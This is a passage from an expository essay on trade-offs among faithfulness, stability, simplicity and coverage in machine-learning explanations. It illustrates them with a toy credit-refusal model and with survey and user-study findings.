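| Short history, high utilisation, and a delinquency or many inquiries | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If only length and wrong decisions count, the three-condition rule is worse than the two-condition one. But the three-condition rule never predicts a refusal that wouldn't happen, so it belongs on the front if avoiding that error also counts. The front therefore depends on which criteria someone thought to include, and it doesn't determine which of the rules on it to choose.

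The three-condition rule never comes out best in a weighted sum of all three columns, whatever the weights. The four-condition rule beats it if a condition is weighted less than a wrong decision, and refusing nobody beats it if a condition is weighted more than two thirds of a wrong decision. At least one of these is always true. A user who only adjusts the weights would therefore never find out that the three-condition rule was an option.

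Finding the whole Pareto front can take a lot of computation. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) looks for explanations that are optimal only among similar ones, because earlier methods produced no answer on larger problems. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) keeps the criteria separate and proposes that each method come with a sheet describing its functions, operation, usability, safety and validation, including its intended audience and purpose.

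### Why the balance depends on the task

Finale Doshi-Velez and several groups of co-authors argue that no single balance suits every use. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying how proteins interact. The applicant needs a short list in which changing any item would make a difference. The scientist can discard wrong items but can't recover a discovery the explanation left out, so a long list with some errors is better than a short one with gaps.

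Murdoch and colleagues similarly use their criterion of relevancy to a particular audience to choose between an accurate model and an accurate description of the model. Someone auditing a model for fairness may prioritize an accurate description, while someone using interpretations to design better features may care only about the model's accuracy.

These examples are convincing about which criteria should come first, but they don't give weights. They can also lead to different priorities for the same person. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that a refused applicant may prefer a simple explanation to a faithful one, whereas Subhash and colleagues want the applicant's list to contain no false items.

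### What people say they want

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explanation methods and 32 people with investing experience to rate the importance of twelve criteria from 1 to 5 for different uses. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loan decisions or medical diagnosis. The investors, recruited online, considered only an investment tool and first practised telling the criteria apart. The table gives the highest average ratings for both groups combined, except in the first row, which only experts rated.

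| Use | Three highest-rated criteria |
|---|---|
| Improving the model | faithfulness 4.61, stability 4.27, showing the model's uncertainty 4.24 |
| Judging what the system can do | ease of understanding, showing uncertainty, openness about the explanation's limits, all 4.24 |
| Making a decision with the system's help | showing uncertainty 4.31, openness about limits 4.24, faithfulness 4.22 |
| Adjusting how the system behaves | openness about limits 4.46, showing uncertainty 4.34, faithfulness 4.31 |
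| Learning about the subject | stability 4.27, faithfulness 4.24, ease of understanding 4.19 |
| Auditing the model | faithfulness 4.66, openness about limits 4.36, coverage 4.28 |

Among the experts, priorities varied with the use (p = 0.038) but not detectably with the application. Coverage showed one of the larger differences, scoring 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for making a decision. Compactness ranked second to last overall, at 3.22, although much research concerns the conflict between compactness and faithfulness. The investors cared more than the experts about explanations tailored to them (3.88 against 3.14).

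Liao and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is critical but that people will compromise on it in some contexts. The evidence for a compromise is weak. Faithfulness got its lowest rating for judging what a system can do, but even there it averaged 4.10, just 0.14 below the highest average. A slightly lower rating also doesn't show that people would accept a less faithful explanation.

They also suggest using the ratings to set the weights in a weighted sum. For auditing, compactness was rated 2.84 and faithfulness 4.66. If these ratings were used directly as weights, a gain of one unit in compactness would make up for a loss of 0.6 units in faithfulness. Nobody in the survey was asked about such a trade-off, and few auditors would accept it.

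### Whether preferences match performance

The survey measured opinions, and Liao and colleagues warn that people may behave differently. Nofshin and colleagues later measured performance. They gave 156 people attributions about the health of imaginary aliens. Some attributions were as faithful as possible, while others were stable, had few non-zero numbers, or both.

People did best with the faithful attributions when they had to detect whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis, which fits the high rating for faithfulness in auditing. Stable attributions worked best when people had to predict whether a change in one measurement would raise or lower a risk score. Over all participants, however, stable attributions clearly beat only the attributions with few numbers, and the other expected differences appeared only among the better-performing half.

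The risk score followed a general trend with small ups and downs. The "faithful" attributions described the ups and downs, while the stable ones described the trend, so the stable ones were arguably the more accurate account of what participants had to predict. The result is therefore weak evidence that people benefit from less faithful explanations. Some participants also ignored the stable attributions and worked out the pattern from the practice cases.

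Each group had only about ten people, and the researchers chose models and test cases for which simulated users had shown a difference. The experiment shows that the best criterion can change with the task, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Other experiments show that satisfaction is a poor guide to performance. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people given explanations they could act on scored higher, but their survey ratings did not differ significantly from those of people given empty explanations or none. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that people's ratings depended more on how well they had done than on which explanation they had received.

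The explanations people prefer sometimes also help them perform better. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) compared explanations in words, maps of feature importance and decision trees. Explanations in words were the most popular and led to better performance than the maps. But people who preferred the maps did not perform best with them, so letting each user choose a format would not necessarily have helped.

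### Whether the criteria improve together

Many explanations are not on the Pareto front, so they can be improved on several criteria at once. Tadesse and colleagues varied the sampling width of LIME and SmoothGrad, which people often treat as a way to trade faithfulness for stability. For some functions, changing the width made both worse. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) combines attributions from several methods, with weights chosen so that the result is provably more stable and more faithful by the paper's measures.

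Results are mixed on whether smoothing, which averages explanations over similar inputs, makes explanations more faithful. Subhash and colleagues report that Yeh and colleagues proved that smoothing increases faithfulness under certain assumptions, and that Bansal and colleagues found that it can greatly reduce faithfulness.

Tadesse and colleagues state that faithfulness, stability, smoothness (similar values for similar features) and simplicity can't all be optimal at once unless the model is linear, but under their own definitions even a linear model isn't enough. For the model 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q, the faithful list is the same for every applicant, so it is perfectly stable. But they measure complexity by adding up the sizes of the attributions, so the simplest list is always all zeros, which isn't faithful to this model. Other conflicts, such as the Attribution Impossibility for rankings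 that must hold after retraining, don't depend on such definitions.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether training a model to have better explanations improves everything else. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and used a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image as a misleading clue to the label. They then trained image classifiers in several ways to rely on the clothing instead. Some methods penalised attributions outside the clothing, and others changed the training images, for example by showing the clothing alone.

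The researchers measured robustness as accuracy once the clue no longer predicted the label, not as the stability of an explanation. Changing the images raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while penalising attributions raised it by at most 1.6. But penalising attributions did more for plausibility, increasing the share of the attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average.

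Faithfulness did not follow either of these. When the background was a strong clue, training on the clothing alone made a network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods tested. With the coloured square, a combination of training methods increased accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again. The explanations had apparently shifted towards the clothing more than the network had.

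A lower faithfulness score doesn't mean the new network is worse, because an explanation that points to the coloured square is faithful if the network relies on the square. Dembinsky and colleagues used artificial images and one family of faithfulness tests, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere. But the cases show that a model's explanations can look right even when it isn't using the right evidence. The researchers connect this to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

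### Four explanations of one refusal

The credit model allows an exact comparison of four candidates:

- a two-factor notice: "past delinquency; number of recent inquiries"
- the full attribution: 2 for history, 2 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries
- the statement "with lower card utilisation you would have been approved"
- the formula, 4·H·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q

Suppose every reader also knows that the applicant's score is 9.5, the limit is 6, and the reference applicant has no marks. In the table, coverage is the number of the sixteen possible applicants whose decision a reader can be certain of. The last column uses the earlier test of ten changes to the application, each removing one or two marks.

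| Explanation | What it is faithful to | Simplicity | Coverage | Correct predictions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor notice | the largest shares of the score | 2 factors | 1 | 3 or 5 |
| Full attribution | the division of the 9.5 points | 4 factors, 4 numbers | 2 | 8 |
| Utilisation statement | the effect of one change | 1 factor | 2 | 6 |
| Formula | every score | 4 factors, 3 numbers, a product | 16 | 10 |

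A reader of the notice makes five correct predictions if they expect approval after correcting either factor, and three if they expect to have to correct both. A reader of the utilisation statement expects approval whenever the changes include utilisation.

The attribution lists every feature, but its coverage is surprisingly low. A different model could add 8 points for having any mark at all, plus 1 for a delinquency and 0.5 for many inquiries. It would produce the same attribution for this applicant but refuse everyone except the reference applicant. The utilisation statement covers much more if the lender adds that a mark never lowers the score. It then determines nine decisions, because everyone with low utilisation must be approved. Adding the same fact to the attribution does not increase its coverage.

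For the applicant, the utilisation statement is the best of the three shorter explanations. It is true, easy to act on and useful for checking the record for errors, although it doesn't mention that a longer history would also be enough. The notice is also true, but the applicant would still be refused after correcting either of its two factors. The attribution supports more correct predictions overall, but it leads to wrong predictions for both of the single changes that would bring approval. The formula is better than all of these for an applicant who can use it, but many can't.

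An auditor needs coverage far more than simplicity. The notice and the utilisation statement are nearly useless for checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature, because they may omit a feature that affects the score. The attribution can also give zero to a feature that matters, if the applicant and the reference have the same value for it. Only the formula rules out a hidden influence. An auditor who can't get a readable formula would have to run the model on many changed inputs.

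A developer looking for mistakes can start with the attribution. If it gave points to an application number, the developer would know where to look. It can't show that history and utilisation matter only together, so the developer needs the formula or further runs to find a mistake in the term that combines them. The notice is quicker to read but could leave out the faulty feature, and the utilisation statement gives the result of only one change, which the developer could easily test anyway. In a model with thousands of features, the formula would lose its advantage and the attribution would be more useful as a first look.

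The utilisation statement is at least as good as the notice in every column, so the notice is not on the Pareto front. The notice would return to the front if we added a criterion such as "names the factors behind most of the points", because its two factors account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points. A notice of this kind can also satisfy US law.

### Whether faithfulness is ever worth trading

One view is that other criteria should count only once an explanation is faithful to the model. Nofshin and colleagues give an extreme example in its favour: an attribution of zero for every feature is perfectly simple but contains no information. The opposing view is that any explanation people can use must simplify, so insisting on faithfulness would leave only the model itself as an explanation.

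Much of this disagreement comes from treating omissions as errors. The utilisation statement leaves out most of the credit model but is still true, so a short explanation of that model doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, a participant who rated faithfulness lower for newcomers to a system explained that "some omission on details may be beneficial for first-comers". That is a reason to reduce coverage rather than faithfulness.

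The precondition is harder to meet for large models, because a short general description of one will usually have exceptions. One solution is to include the exceptions in the claim. For example, "the lender refuses people with a short history and high utilisation" can be corrected to "the lender refuses three of the four kinds of applicant with both marks", which is almost as short. Participants in the survey rated this openness about limits second only to faithfulness.

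Even when an explanation comes with an error rate, an applicant can't tell whether their own case is an exception. An explanation can also be true but insufficient, as the two-factor notice was. The precondition is defensible if it requires an explanation to be at least as accurate as it is presented as being, and allows coverage and precision to vary with the use.

How precise an explanation must be depends partly on whether the reader can check it. A developer can work with a rough attribution because they can rerun the model before changing anything. A credit applicant who can't run the model may spend months paying off a card because of one sentence in an explanation, so the lender should test that exact change in the model before sending the explanation.
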